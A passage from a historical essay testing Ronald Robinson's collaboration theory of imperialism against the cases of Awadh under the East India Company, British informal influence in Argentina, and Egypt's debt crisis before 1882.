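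Robinson's theory is valuable mainly if changes in the terms of local help determine when an outside power takes over. This is much less obvious than the fact that empires need local help. Since nearly every country under foreign influence had collaborators, their presence can't explain why some of these countries lost their independence and others kept it. The explanation has to be differences in how well collaborators could keep their bargains. A historian who uses the takeover itself as the only evidence that a bargain had broken down is reasoning in a circle, as with the 1953 rule.

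### Who counts as a collaborator?

Robinson wrote mostly about rulers and high politics. Bührer and colleagues want to extend the subject to clerks, interpreters, soldiers, teachers, women and people on the margins of colonial society. Such people could upset an arrangement that their superiors wanted to keep, even if they rarely decided whether a country kept its independence. If soldiers mutiny or tax collectors keep the money, their ruler can no longer do what he agreed to do, however willing he is. Robinson's domestic bargain depends on what these people will accept, yet he described it mainly from the ruler's point of view.

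The foreign side also had more than one interest, so treating "the outside power" as one party to a bargain leaves some people out. Bührer and colleagues give the example of T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who helped lead the Arab revolt against the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. At the peace conference in Paris, he advised Prince Faisal's delegation and often sided with the Arabs against the powers that planned to divide the region. Some of his countrymen accused him of having "gone native". Men in his position, much like collaborators, had to keep the trust of both their own government and the people they worked with.

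### Coercion

Guha's more serious objection, made in *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), is that the British state in India rested more on coercion than on persuasion. In his analysis, rulers dominate by some mixture of coercion and persuasion, and their subjects respond with some mixture of collaboration and resistance. Guha calls a government hegemonic only if persuasion outweighs coercion. He argues that Britain's government at home met this condition but its government in India never did.

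Guha was criticizing the "Cambridge school" of historians of India, especially Anil Seal and Gallagher. They had described Indian politics largely as competition for the jobs, influence and other rewards that British government offered. Guha disliked their vocabulary of bargaining, contractors and subcontractors because it suggested an open market. He pointed out that landlords received most of the land, irrigation mainly helped rich farmers, and the upper castes monopolized education and the posts that required it. Even after decades of agitation, the constitution of 1935 gave the vote to only 14 per cent of adults, an estimate he considered inflated. He thought the Cambridge historians made collaboration appear to have triumphed over resistance, and so wrongly implied that Indians had consented to British rule.

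Some of this criticism does not apply to Robinson. Guha objected that Seal's account, in which the British built the framework of politics and Indians fitted themselves into it, left Indians with no will of their own. Robinson had argued nearly the reverse, that local politics limited what Europeans could do. He also recognized that Europeans could force elites to cooperate. But the language of bargains does make it easy to overlook the threats behind a deal. Bührer and colleagues warn that European agents collected declarations of consent, often by coercion, to justify their actions to rival powers and to their own governments. Queen Pomare IV of Tahiti's signature accepting a French protectorate could pass for evidence of a bargain, but she had signed under threat. "Against my will I signed my name," she wrote to Queen Victoria in 1843, in a letter that Rigby reproduces.

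Force can also install a collaborator who has no bargain with his own people. Rigby writes that Kalākaua, who became king of Hawaii in 1874, looks like a "classic collaborator" in Robinson's model. Yet he needed an escort of American marines with a Gatling gun to take the throne, because the commoners overwhelmingly preferred Emma Kaleleonalani. The theory can accommodate such a ruler, but it implies that keeping him in power will be expensive, since foreign force has to make up for the loyalty he lacks. A ruler's growing need for foreign troops to collect his taxes may therefore be a useful sign that his domestic bargain is failing, even while he still does everything the foreigners ask.

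Bührer and colleagues observe that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it by violence. Outside powers dealing with independent states could do the same, by bombarding a port or seizing a customs house and then sailing away. These punitive expeditions were a third response to breakdown, besides retreat and takeover. They cost less than governing and sometimes restored the old arrangement for years.

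### Patrons, clients and cooperation

*Patrons, Clients, and Empire*, Colin Newbury's study of chiefs and colonial rule in Asia, Africa and the Pacific, uses the relationship between patron and client to explain how a few European officials governed so many societies for so long. In this relationship, a powerful person protects and rewards a weaker one in exchange for loyalty and service. Newbury rejects "collaboration" and "indirect rule" as explanations and looks instead to the hierarchies that existed before the Europeans came. A chief who already owed service to a king and protected villagers could accept a European governor as a new patron without learning a new kind of politics.

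Newbury's model explains better than Robinson's why the loss of one collaborator need not end foreign influence. The patron can promote another client from the same hierarchy. The model also allows for cases in which Europeans did not start as patrons. At Hyderabad, the court at first regarded the British as possible clients, or at best as auxiliaries. But Bührer and colleagues consider the model too narrow for general use because it fits only premodern kinds of unequal relationship. It would not suit an elected government raising a loan in London, for example.

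Bührer and her co-editors prefer "cooperation" to "collaboration". They point out that French and German readers associate "collaboration" with those who worked for the Nazi occupiers, and that people in former colonies have used the word to accuse whole groups of betraying the nation, though many of the accused lived before the nation existed. The word also implies that a person must either collaborate or resist, when many did both. "Cooperation" can describe both equal and unequal partners, as long as the weaker one has some power to bargain.

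The editors admit that their own term, "cooperation", can make exploitation sound friendly, and that even "forced cooperation" is too mild for slavery. They reserve "collaboration" for people who chose to serve an empire knowing that it would damage their society. They suggest Ghulam Husain Khan as an example, whose family had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal as officials. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he could describe how the East India Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal's wealth and did not believe the British would ever understand the country.

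This division by motive is useful for judging individuals but less helpful for explaining takeovers. Ghulam Husain Khan's knowledge of government was equally valuable to the Company whether he served it out of ambition, fear or the lack of another employer. His motives matter if they affected how long he would stay and what he would do when he got a better offer. Robinson's neutral definition works well enough for explaining takeovers, provided historians do not take collaboration as proof of consent.

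### Three predictions

A government's record on treaties, debts and foreign merchants shows only whether it kept its bargain with the foreigners. Historians can assess the bargain at home by looking at tax receipts, the army's loyalty and the government's ability to put down revolts without foreign help. If Robinson was right, the evidence on both bargains should support three predictions.

1. Before a takeover, collaborators should already have stopped delivering what the outside power wanted, or have lost the authority they needed to deliver it. It would count against the theory if an outside power took over a country whose government was still obeyed at home and still meeting foreign demands.

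2. Collaborators should lose their following after foreign demands rise, or after the rewards they can share out at home shrink. If a government collapsed for reasons unconnected with its foreign partners, such as a disputed succession, there would still have been a breakdown, but conflict between the two bargains would not have caused it.

3. If another local group can deliver what the outside power wants, the outside power should work through that group and leave the country its independence. Takeovers should occur mainly where it looked for a replacement and found none. Cases in which it passed over a capable and willing successor in order to govern for itself would suggest that it wanted the territory for other reasons.

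## Awadh: from protected ally to annexed province, 1765–1858

Awadh, which the British spelled Oudh or Oude, was a rich state on the Ganges plain in northern India. Its rulers, the nawabs, had started as provincial governors under the Mughal emperors, but by the mid-eighteenth century they were largely independent. In 1764 the East India Company, a British trading company that was taking over the government of Bengal, defeated the nawab Shuja-ud-Daula and his allies at Buxar. The Company restored most of his territory in 1765 and made him an ally. It protected his dynasty until 1856, when it deposed the last king for governing badly.

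### How the subsidiary alliance worked

The Company controlled Awadh through a subsidiary alliance. Under such a treaty, it kept troops in an Indian ruler's territory and promised to defend him, and he paid for the troops in cash or land. He had to conduct his foreign relations through the Company, get its permission to employ other Europeans, and accept a British official, the Resident, at his court. The Company got a larger army than it could have afforded by itself.

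Fisher (1984), in *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, describes how a single Resident could control a state through "advice" to its prince. British officials later copied the system in Malaya and in East and West Africa to avoid the expense of annexation. A Resident needed a lot of local help, so he relied on Indian secretaries who knew court etiquette, and he cultivated the ruler's relatives, who could be valuable informants or dangerous enemies. Many Residents preferred intimidation to the tact that their superiors in Calcutta recommended.

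The alliance protected a nawab against invaders, rebels and his own brothers. But he owed the East India Company the same sum in good years and bad, and the Company already had an army in his country.

### Rising subsidies and the cession of 1801

The treaty of 1765, as quoted in Hansard's record of an 1806 Commons debate, required the nawab to pay for Company troops only when they came to help him against an attack. Within a decade the Company was keeping a brigade in Awadh permanently and charging him for it every month. In 1782 the next nawab, Asaf-ud-Daula, was so far behind with his payments that he seized his mother's treasure, with British help, to pay the Company. She was one of the most powerful people at his court. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, declared that for nine years the Company had taken 34 lakh (3.4 million) rupees a year from Awadh by "unjustifiable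 extortion", a remark Book Excerptise quotes from James Mill's history of British India.

Cornwallis reduced the subsidy to 50 lakh, but it soon rose again. In 1798 his successor, John Shore, deposed a young nawab on the ground that he was not his supposed father's son, and installed Saadat Ali Khan, who promised to pay 76 lakh. *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805*, a manuscript essay, gives the terms as 13,000 British troops for about £750,000 a year.

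Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general that year, wanted a larger force in case the Afghans invaded, and thought the soldiers of the nawab, Saadat Ali, were worse than useless. He sent more regiments and charged the nawab for them despite his protests. When the nawab spoke of abdicating, Wellesley tried to get the whole government of Awadh for the Company, and the nawab changed his mind. In January 1801 Wellesley told him to either hand over the administration or cede enough land to pay for the troops permanently.

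Saadat Ali ceded about half his territory that November. GS Notes' *Annexation of Awadh* puts the revenue of the ceded land at about 130 lakh a year, compared with the 76 lakh subsidy. This comparison exaggerates the Company's gain because it leaves out the cost of the extra regiments.

Robinson's theory predicts that rising foreign demands will ruin a collaborator, as they did in Awadh. But the Company did more than respond to a local failure. It decided how many troops Awadh needed and what they cost, and Wellesley had tried to take over the whole government before he settled for half the land.

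### Annexation for misgovernment

In 1801 the nawab ceded territory to the Company in place of the annual subsidy. The new treaty also obliged him to govern his remaining territory for the prosperity of his subjects, with the Company's advice. The Company could now find him in breach for treating them badly, even if he gave it everything it wanted for itself.

Awadh continued to provide the Company with money and soldiers. Papers listed in The National Archives' *Saadat Ali Khan, Nawab of Oudh* concern several loans that the Company negotiated with Awadh's ruler between October 1814 and May 1815. Many of the soldiers in the Company's Bengal army came from Awadh's villages.

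In 1837 the Company chose another ruler, and the Resident made him sign a promise of complete submission, which even the government in Calcutta considered undignified. The treaty that followed let the Company take over the state's management if it was misruled, according to *Oude*, a page by the British family-history society FIBIS. The Company's directors in London refused to ratify the treaty.

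In 1847 the governor-general gave the new king, Wajid Ali Shah, two years to reform. Lord Dalhousie, who became governor-general in January 1848, wrote in a private letter that year that Awadh and Hyderabad were both "on the highroad to be taken under our management". In 1851 he described Awadh as "a cherry that will drop into our mouth one day". CUET Mock, an exam-preparation site that quotes this remark, adds that the British thought Awadh's soil was good for indigo and cotton. Dalhousie evidently expected to acquire Awadh, and liked the idea, years before he annexed it.

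He did not invent the disorder, though. William Sleeman, who became Resident in 1849, was known as a friend of the Indian states. He toured Awadh and reported that the hopes of 1801 had not been met in fifty years. But he opposed annexation and instead wanted British officers to run the government and spend its revenue in Awadh.

In February 1856 Wajid Ali Shah refused to sign a treaty giving up his government, so the Company annexed Awadh and exiled him to Calcutta. The British cabinet had approved the decision, as Argyll, then a member, recalled in *India under Dalhousie and Canning*. The Company had chosen Awadh's ruler in 1798 and 1837, but this time it did not replace the king with one of his relatives. That counts against Robinson's theory, which predicts that an outside power annexes a state only when it cannot find another local partner.

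### Who caused the misgovernment?

When the Commons debated Wellesley's conduct, one of his defenders argued, according to Hansard, that Awadh had needed reform before the treaty of 1798 because its treasury was empty and its farmland neglected. But by 1798 Awadh had been paying for Company troops for more than twenty years, so its condition then can't show how well the nawabs would have governed without the British.

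In *A study of a dying culture*, published in Seminar, the historian Rudrangshu Mukherjee blames the British for much of Awadh's trouble. The Company repeatedly raised its charges for troops, and trade by the Company and private European merchants drew wealth out of Awadh from 1765. Mukherjee considers the later rulers' notorious indolence a reasonable response to having so little left to decide.

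The financial part of this argument works best for the years before 1801. After that, Awadh no longer paid a regular subsidy and had enough money to lend to the Company. For the later decades, the nawab's loss of military power is a better explanation. He had disbanded much of his army and could no longer control the taluqdars, powerful landholders who collected revenue from groups of villages and often kept armed men and forts. He had to ask for British troops to make them pay. Those troops also protected him from rebellion and invasion, which might otherwise have forced him to govern better or cost him the throne.

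Lord William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, also blamed the system for the misrule. In his view Awadh had a "pageant king" and a Resident who behaved like a schoolmaster and dictator.

Other states under British protection did much better. Mysore was vaccinating people against smallpox by 1806, and Travancore announced free primary education in 1817. The subsidiary alliance therefore didn't make bad government inevitable. In Awadh, heavy early payments and then the loss of half the country left the ruler particularly weak, and the Company's protection allowed a weak government to last for decades.

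### The doctrine of lapse

Dalhousie also annexed states whose governments he did not accuse of misrule. Hindu rulers without a son customarily adopted an heir, and earlier governors-general had usually recognized the adoption. Under the doctrine of lapse, Dalhousie generally refused to recognize it and claimed the state for the Company. According to The Victorian Web's *India in 1856*, Satara lapsed in 1848, and Nagpur and Jhansi in 1853.

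In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) counted eight states whose rulers died without a natural heir while Dalhousie was in office. The British permanently annexed four of them. Of the 65 other states in the data, Dalhousie annexed three: Punjab after a war, Berar for unpaid debts and Awadh for misrule. A state was about ten times as likely to lose its independence if its ruler died without a natural heir. Between 1836 and 1847, fifteen rulers died without heirs, but the Company annexed only one of their states for that reason.

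These annexations are hard to reconcile with the idea that takeover follows the failure of indirect control, because they came after a change in the governor-general's policy. A ruler's dying childless did not mean his government had stopped working, and an adopted son could have continued it under the same treaty.

Most of British India came under direct rule in other ways. Of the 269 present-day Indian districts that Iyer classified, the British conquered 176, mostly in wars with states they had never controlled. They annexed 17 by lapse and 15 for misrule. Indian rulers ceded or granted the other 61, usually because they had failed to pay debts or tribute. The cessions and annexations for misrule account for fewer than a third of the districts, even if all of them count as breakdowns of indirect control.

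### The revolt of 1857 and the end of annexation

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern and central India. Awadh became one of its main centres. British officials there had disbanded most of the king's army and taken many villages from the taluqdars. Displaced landholders and former soldiers joined the mutineers, many of whom had families in Awadh. The rebels put Wajid Ali Shah's young son on the throne at Lucknow, and the boy's mother, Begum Hazrat Mahal, became a leader of the revolt. Some taluqdars who had resisted the king's tax collectors now fought in his son's name. They were also fighting for their own land, but the dynasty clearly still had some authority.

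Many princes helped the British with soldiers and equipment. After the revolt the Crown took over the Company's territories, and on 1 November 1858 officials published a proclamation from Queen Victoria. In the text reprinted by a New Zealand newspaper (*India*, Papers Past), she promised to keep all treaties with the princes and protect inherited rights in land, and declared, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." The government later sent the princes written guarantees that it would recognize adopted heirs.

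The Crown kept Awadh but made a new bargain with the taluqdars. The governor-general, Lord Canning, confiscated most of the land and then restored it to those who submitted. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, describe a wider change in land policy after the revolt, as the British tried to keep the support of large landlords.

The British still intervened when princes governed badly. Between 1858 and 1947 they deposed the ruler of 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's data, usually installing a relative instead. Only one more district came under direct rule, and Britain got it in exchange for other land. Misrule no longer led to annexation, because the British had learned from the revolt how dangerous annexation could be and how useful the princes were.

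### Did direct rule govern better?

Dalhousie justified the annexation of Awadh as a benefit to its people. Iyer's study allows a partial test of such claims by comparing conditions after Indian independence in districts the British had ruled directly with those in the princes' former territories. In a simple comparison, the directly ruled districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields, but the British had chosen better land. Their districts averaged about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, against 1,080 in the princely states.

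To get around this problem, Iyer used the deaths of childless rulers between 1848 and 1856 as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changed a district's chance of coming under direct rule but should not otherwise have affected its later development. The sample included only places that the British had not annexed before 1848. The effect of direct rule is then

*effect = (difference in the later outcome) ÷ (difference in the chance of direct rule)*

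where both differences are between districts whose ruler died childless in those years and all the others. Such a death raised the chance of direct rule by about 67 percentage points. Decades later, in 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 points lower in the affected districts. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 gives an estimated loss of about 20 points from direct rule, in a sample where 43 per cent of villages had such roads.

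With this method, the agricultural advantage of direct rule disappeared. Directly ruled districts had 37 per cent fewer villages with middle schools and 70 per cent fewer with small health centres. They also had more poverty and higher infant mortality. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed states for that reason. These deaths had no significant effect on public services overall.

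The evidence still depends on only four lapsed states. When Iyer compared only districts within the same present-day Indian state, the estimated effect on public services fell by about three-quarters, though it remained marginally significant. The gaps also narrowed with time. Iyer and Weir report that the gaps had closed by 2001 and credit government programmes for poorly served areas, but their 2001 estimate for middle schools was about as large as in 1991 and too imprecise to rule out a gap. By 2011 that estimate was close to zero. A 2021 Cato Institute study of night-time lighting found that directly ruled areas grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly after India's economic reforms of 1991.

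Iyer thinks the princes provided better schools and roads because they ruled for longer than British officials and could lose their thrones for governing badly. A British official who did badly usually just moved to another district. But states whose rulers the British had deposed did no better than the directly ruled districts. The threat of removal may have improved government in other princely states, but there is little sign in these results that replacing Wajid Ali Shah would have given Awadh better schools and roads than annexation did.

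## Argentina: British influence that never became rule

The East India Company annexed Awadh even though its king was still giving it most of what it wanted. Argentine governments stopped paying their British creditors twice, closed the main river to British ships and finally took over the British railways, yet Britain never ruled the country. Historians therefore use Argentina as the standard example of informal empire without annexation.

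Britain tried conquest first. Its troops occupied Buenos Aires in 1806, when the city still belonged to Spain, but local forces drove them out and defeated a second expedition in 1807. Rock (2019) writes in *The British in Argentina* that these defeats stifled hopes of a British colony there. Britain occupied the Falkland Islands, which Argentina still claims, in 1833, but never again tried to conquer the mainland.

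### The treaty of 1825

Spanish rule in Buenos Aires collapsed in 1810, and British merchants settled there to sell textiles and buy Peruvian silver. Gallagher and Robinson quote Foreign Secretary George Canning's 1824 remark about Spanish America: "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English."

In February 1825 Britain signed a commercial treaty with the United Provinces of the River Plate, the forerunner of Argentina, and so recognized their independence. In the text, which Nunez printed in an account of the country that year, each side promised to charge the other's goods no more than those of any other foreign country, so Britain got no special tariff. British residents had to obey local laws, but they could worship as Protestants and were exempt from military service and forced loans. If the two governments quarrelled, peaceable British merchants could stay and keep trading.

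These terms were more equal on paper than in practice. British and local ships would pay the same harbour dues, for example, but a ship counted as local only if it was built in the United Provinces and at least three-quarters of its crew were citizens. The country had very few such ships, while Britain had the largest merchant fleet in the world.

Nunez, who hoped to attract European capital, denied that Buenos Aires had learned its principles from the British. The British had proposed the treaty in nearly its final form, but the province had announced equal treatment for all nations in 1822 and already charged the same duties on English, French and German goods. Ranchers wanted foreign buyers for their hides, and the government wanted recognition from Britain, the leading naval power, while Spain still claimed the country.

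Buenos Aires borrowed £1 million in London in 1824 through the bank Baring Brothers. It had stopped paying by 1828, and its creditors waited until 1857 for a settlement. The British government did not use force to collect the debt.

### Rosas and the closed river

Britain did use force in the 1840s, in a dispute over river navigation. Juan Manuel de Rosas, a rancher who governed Buenos Aires for most of the period from 1829 to 1852, made the inland provinces trade through the port of Buenos Aires, where his government collected the duties. He kept foreign ships off the Paraná, the main route into the interior, and backed a siege of Montevideo, the rival port across the estuary.

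In 1845 Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires, and their warships fought their way up the Paraná with a convoy of merchant ships. Even then Britain's aims were limited. According to Rock, the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, forbade his envoy to infringe the sovereign rights of Buenos Aires. The local government proposed, through a leading British merchant, a relationship that Rock considers identical to informal empire. The blockade hurt British merchants in the city, and Rosas held out. Britain lifted the blockade in 1847 and accepted in an 1849 treaty that Argentine law governed the Paraná.

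Justo José de Urquiza, the governor of a river province, overthrew Rosas in 1852. He had his own cattle products to export and disliked sending them through Buenos Aires. His government signed a treaty opening the rivers in July 1853, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain and the Argentine Confederation for the free Navigation*. Gallagher and Robinson thought the attraction of British trade had done more than British intervention to remove Rosas. They left out the Brazilian troops who fought on Urquiza's side, but a willing Argentine government did give Britain the river access it had failed to win by force.

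Robinson's theory can explain why Britain had no reason to govern Argentina after 1853, since by then it had found a better collaborator. The theory is less able to explain why Britain gave way to Rosas in 1849, before anyone had replaced him.

### Railways, loans and landowners

British investors began to put large sums into Argentina in the 1860s. They wanted governments that paid their debts, honoured contracts and let companies send profits home. Landowners gained because railways let them sell wheat or cattle from distant land, which then rose in value. Lewis notes in *Britain, the Argentine and Railway Imperialism* that H. S. Ferns, a Canadian historian of British-Argentine relations, also counted workers and the Argentine state among those who gained.

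Average income in Argentina nearly tripled between 1870 and 1913, from about $1,300 to $3,800 at 1990 prices, while in Brazil it rose only from $713 to $811, in the figures Lewis reproduces. By 1914 foreigners, mainly the British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets apart from land, according to Hopkins (1994) in *Informal Empire in Argentina*.

The large landowners who dominated Argentine politics had their own reasons to protect British investors. If the government defaulted, London would stop lending, railway building would slow and the landowners' estates would lose value. The government also needed trade to grow, because it relied largely on customs duties for revenue. British officials therefore did not have to make threats. Attard notes that Robinson's high opinion of settlers as collaborators extended to Latin America.

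Argentine landowners and British investors disagreed on some matters. Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, points out that ranchers profited when the paper currency depreciated, since they sold abroad for foreign money and exchanged it for cheap pesos. British railway companies suffered from it, because they collected fares in pesos and paid their shareholders in sterling. The landowners enforced the parts of the arrangement that benefited them.

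Lewis describes how the state determined the railway companies' routes, stations, timetables and charges. By about 1900 the companies were complaining that they needed official permission for trivial changes. When officials refused, a company had to bargain with them, much as it would have in other countries.

### The Baring crisis

In the 1880s Argentina doubled its exports but increased its foreign debt sevenfold. It owed fixed sums in gold or sterling, while its export earnings varied and it collected taxes largely in paper pesos. Each fall in the peso made the debt harder to pay.

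Baring Brothers got into trouble over a smaller venture, a private company that took over the water supply and drains of Buenos Aires. Barings was left holding about £1.85 million of the company's £2 million in ordinary shares, according to the Baring Archive's *Agents in Argentina*. In 1890 President Miguel Juárez Celman fell from power after a revolt, and that November the Bank of England had to organize a rescue of Barings. Argentina could not pay its debts in full.

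In July 1891 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, said that the British government had been pressed to insist on the reform of Argentine finances but was "not disposed to encroach on the functions of Providence", according to the Waikato Times' *General Outlook*. In the same speech he mocked Canning's grand claims for his South American policy. The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury at the Mansion House* praised him for distrusting foreign ministers who wanted to play Providence.

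Instead, the creditors negotiated through a committee under Lord Rothschild and in 1893 agreed to reduced interest for several years. Argentina resumed full payments in 1897, a year early, and returned to the gold standard in 1899. In *The Baring Crisis Revisited*, Ferns (1992) used the archives of the Bank of England and the banks involved, and concluded that policies the Argentine government devised and enforced had made the solution possible.

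Hopkins accepts that Argentine initiatives mattered but stresses how few choices the government had. In 1892 it tried and failed to borrow in the United States. To meet the terms of the settlement, it sold state railways, mostly to British companies. Two of the largest Argentine banks had collapsed, leaving the best of the business that followed to a British bank, the London and River Plate.

British creditors could therefore recover most of their money without military force. Invading a country with its own army and millions of people would have put the railways and export trade at risk. The United States was also increasingly able to enforce the Monroe Doctrine against European intervention in the Americas. The main reason default did not lead to takeover, however, was that Argentina's own leaders wanted to restore the country's credit.

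### Beef in 1933, railways in 1948

The Depression gave the British government a more direct way to put pressure on Argentina, which sold almost all its chilled beef exports to Britain. After the Ottawa conference, Argentine ranchers feared that Australia and New Zealand, as empire producers, would take their market.

In May 1933 Vice-President Julio Roca signed an agreement in London with Walter Runciman, president of the Board of Trade. Britain promised not to cut its imports of Argentine chilled beef below the level of mid-1932 except in special circumstances. In return Argentina agreed to lower duties on many British goods, keep coal duty-free and use most of the sterling it earned in Britain for payments there. It also agreed to give British companies in Argentina benevolent treatment. Foreign-owned meatpackers kept 85 per cent of the beef trade.

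The ranchers who fattened cattle for the chilled-beef trade gained most. Other Argentines had to pay for the concessions, and nationalist writers attacked the agreement as a surrender. According to Lewis, cartoonists in these years drew the British railways as an octopus strangling the country. Lewis warns against assuming the same hostility in earlier decades. As late as 1929 President Hipólito Yrigoyen, a populist, praised the railways' contribution to national progress.

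By the 1940s the railway companies were losing traffic to lorries and buses, and their tax privileges, granted in 1907, were about to expire. President Juan Perón's government agreed to buy the railways for £150 million and took possession of them on 1 March 1948. It paid with sterling that Britain either owed Argentina or advanced as payment for food.

Britain did not resist, because the sale relieved British shareholders of a declining business and Britain badly needed Argentine meat. It was also too poor after the war to afford coercing Argentina. Rock writes that Britain's economic presence was negligible by 1955. Britain had lost its influence without finding new collaborators to restore it or trying to rule Argentina directly.

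### Was it control?

Attard notes that Ferns's "Britain's Informal Empire in Argentina" was the second of two articles on informal empire that appeared in 1953. In his 1960 book, Ferns wrote that if imperialism meant control through political power, the verdict on Britain was "unquestionably 'Not Guilty'". Rock treats this as a change of mind. The change was smaller than it looks because, as Attard explains, Ferns had used "informal empire" in Charles Fay's older, non-political sense. In 1953 he had already admired Britain for realizing that it did not need to interfere in Argentine politics.

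Thompson proposed three measures: whether Britain had indirect power over Argentine policy, how the two countries divided the gains, and whether the landed elite served Britain or itself. He found that Britain had little influence before the 1870s and never controlled the economy afterwards, that both sides gained, and that the elite pursued its own interests. He concluded that the informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth".

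Hopkins replied that two of these measures are poor tests, because an unequal relationship can still benefit both sides and collaborators normally act in their own interests. He borrowed the distinction between relational and structural power from Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Relational power is the ability to win a particular bargain by getting someone to do what they otherwise would not. Structural power is the ability to set the rules and the range of choices within which people bargain. Argentina could negotiate the terms of a loan, but London had decided what a borrower must do to get one.

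Hopkins judged British power in Argentina by whether Britain got what it most wanted, security for its investments. He thought it plainly had after the Baring crisis. But he claimed only that Britain had practised "informal imperialism" in finance. Deciding whether this amounted to an informal empire would require research into other parts of Argentine sovereignty, such as foreign policy, defence and education. He also thought British influence was still growing up to 1914, well after the mid-Victorian peak that Gallagher and Robinson had described.

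Hopkins is right that Argentine self-interest does not disprove British power, but his idea of structural power is hard to limit. The United States also borrowed heavily in London during the nineteenth century under rules it had not written, and Britain did not control its government. It is also unclear who held power in Argentina. Lewis, in *Is Imperialism Good for Growth?*, quotes a 1980 article in which the historian Charles Jones judged that there was no British imperialism there if the word means something close to annexation. Hopkins quotes Jones's statement in the same article that by 1914 London controlled "large sections of the Argentine economy". Both statements can be true, because companies with London boards could own railways and banks without the British government directing Argentine policy.

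Thompson later softened his position slightly. In an afterword to *Informal Empire in Latin America*, published in 2008, he wrote that informal empire was "still worth debating", a weaker claim than saying that it had existed in Argentina. The afterword appeared under Thompson's name alone, but according to the publication record for Brown (2008), Brown, the volume's editor, co-wrote it.

### How to tell control from unequal trade

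In 1913 Argentina did about 28 per cent of its foreign trade with Britain, which did less than 5 per cent of its own with Argentina. A rupture would have hurt Argentina far more, and that gave Britain a possible means of pressure. The trade figures cannot settle the dispute, however, because they do not show whether anyone used that pressure.

Better evidence of British control would come from Argentine government papers, which might show that ministers wanted one policy but adopted another because they feared what Britain would do. Fear of losing loans or customers would be weaker evidence, since any lender can refuse a bad risk and any customer can buy elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if the British government had organized the refusal, or if lenders had used it to dictate matters unrelated to repayment.

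Hopkins could object that structural power works partly by shaping what ministers want, so the ministers' papers might record no conflict. Historians can instead compare Argentina with other countries. Ferns, quoted in *D. C. M. Platt The Anatomy of Autonomy*, thought Argentina's course "so patently economically advantageous" that it needed no other explanation. If he was right, similar exporting countries that depended less on London should have made similar choices. Historians can also check whether Argentina treated French and German creditors as well as it treated British ones. Equal treatment would point to the power of creditors in general.

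Argentina looked for an alternative in 1892 by trying to borrow in the United States, but it failed. It had just defaulted, so American bankers had good reason to refuse even without British pressure.

The agreement of 1933 is better evidence of control, because the British government itself threatened Argentina's market and won concessions on matters other than beef. But Britain made a similar bargain that year with Denmark, which had to buy more British coal to keep selling its bacon, and few historians count Denmark as part of Britain's informal empire. Argentina's promise to favour British companies went further. In 1936 the Argentine Congress created a transport corporation for Buenos Aires to protect the British-owned tramways from small independent buses, as the tramway company had wanted. But many bus owners resisted joining, and the corporation never paid the British shareholders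 the return they had expected.

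## Egypt in 1882 and the partition of Africa

After Argentina's default of 1890, its own leaders restored the country's credit, and no foreign officials took charge of its treasury. Egypt defaulted in 1876 and by the end of that year had agreed to British and French control of its finances. In 1882 a British army occupied the country. Robinson and Gallagher relied on this case more than any other. They outlined it in 1953 and made it central to *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), written with Alice Denny.

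Egypt was legally an Ottoman province, but the family of Muhammad Ali, one of its governors, had held it by hereditary right since 1841. These rulers, who later took the title of khedive, had their own army and treasury.

### Debt and foreign control

Muhammad Ali's son Said began borrowing abroad to meet his Suez Canal obligations, and in 1862 he took out Egypt's first state loan, for £3.3 million. His successor, Ismail, borrowed far more and spent much of it on railways, irrigation and the canal. Robinson and Gallagher, in passages reproduced on The Victorian Web, call Ismail the "enlightened Oriental collaborator" of Palmerston's dreams.

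The loans were very expensive. In 1873 Ismail borrowed £32 million, but Egypt received only £20 million of it in cash, according to Lutsky's *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969). It had to pay £3.5 million a year on the loan, more than 17 per cent of the cash it had received. Lutsky puts Egypt's whole foreign debt in 1876 at £94 million, including £26 million of short-term debt at rates of up to 25 per cent.

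In October 1875 the Ottoman government defaulted on its debt, and Ismail could no longer find lenders. He sold his canal shares to the British government for £4 million that November but had to suspend payment on his treasury bonds the following April. In May he set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission of foreigners that received the taxes pledged to the debt directly from the collectors. France, Italy and Austria took the lead in founding it, according to *Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt* (2024). Britain at first refused to nominate a member because it did not want to interfere in Egypt's internal affairs.

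British bondholders disliked the terms, so they sent G. J. Goschen, a banker and former cabinet minister, to Cairo with a French colleague to negotiate better ones. The settlement of November 1876 fixed the main part of the debt at £59 million. At 6 per cent interest, plus 1 per cent to repay the capital, this part alone cost about £4.1 million a year. In 1877 creditors took about £7.5 million of a total revenue of £9.5 million. Under the Dual Control, one British and one French controller supervised the state's income and accounts. The khedive could not borrow or change the pledged taxes without the Caisse's consent. Any member of the Caisse could sue the khedive's government in the mixed courts, which heard foreigners' claims against the Egyptian state.

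A bad harvest then made the taxes harder to collect. In 1878 Ismail had to accept a cabinet with an Englishman, Charles Rivers Wilson, as finance minister and a Frenchman in charge of public works. He also gave up his family's estates as security for another loan of £8.5 million. The Rothschild Archive estimates that his estates had grown to about a fifth of Egypt's farmland. Late that year Wilson insisted on collecting all overdue taxes in Upper Egypt, where famine killed more than 10,000 people. *The ‘Men on the Spot’ and the English Occupation of Egypt* (Schölch, 1976) took this from Wilson's memoirs.

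The new cabinet also put many army officers on half pay, and in February 1879 a crowd of them assaulted Wilson and the prime minister. In April Ismail dismissed his European ministers and presented himself as the leader of Egyptian resistance. Britain and France had the Sultan depose him in June and install his son Tewfik. The Law of Liquidation of 1880 fixed the debt at nearly £98.4 million, according to *Financial Decline*, an online account of Ismail's borrowing. The law lowered the interest on the main debt to 4 per cent and reserved about half of Egypt's revenue for creditors.

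### Urabi and the invasion

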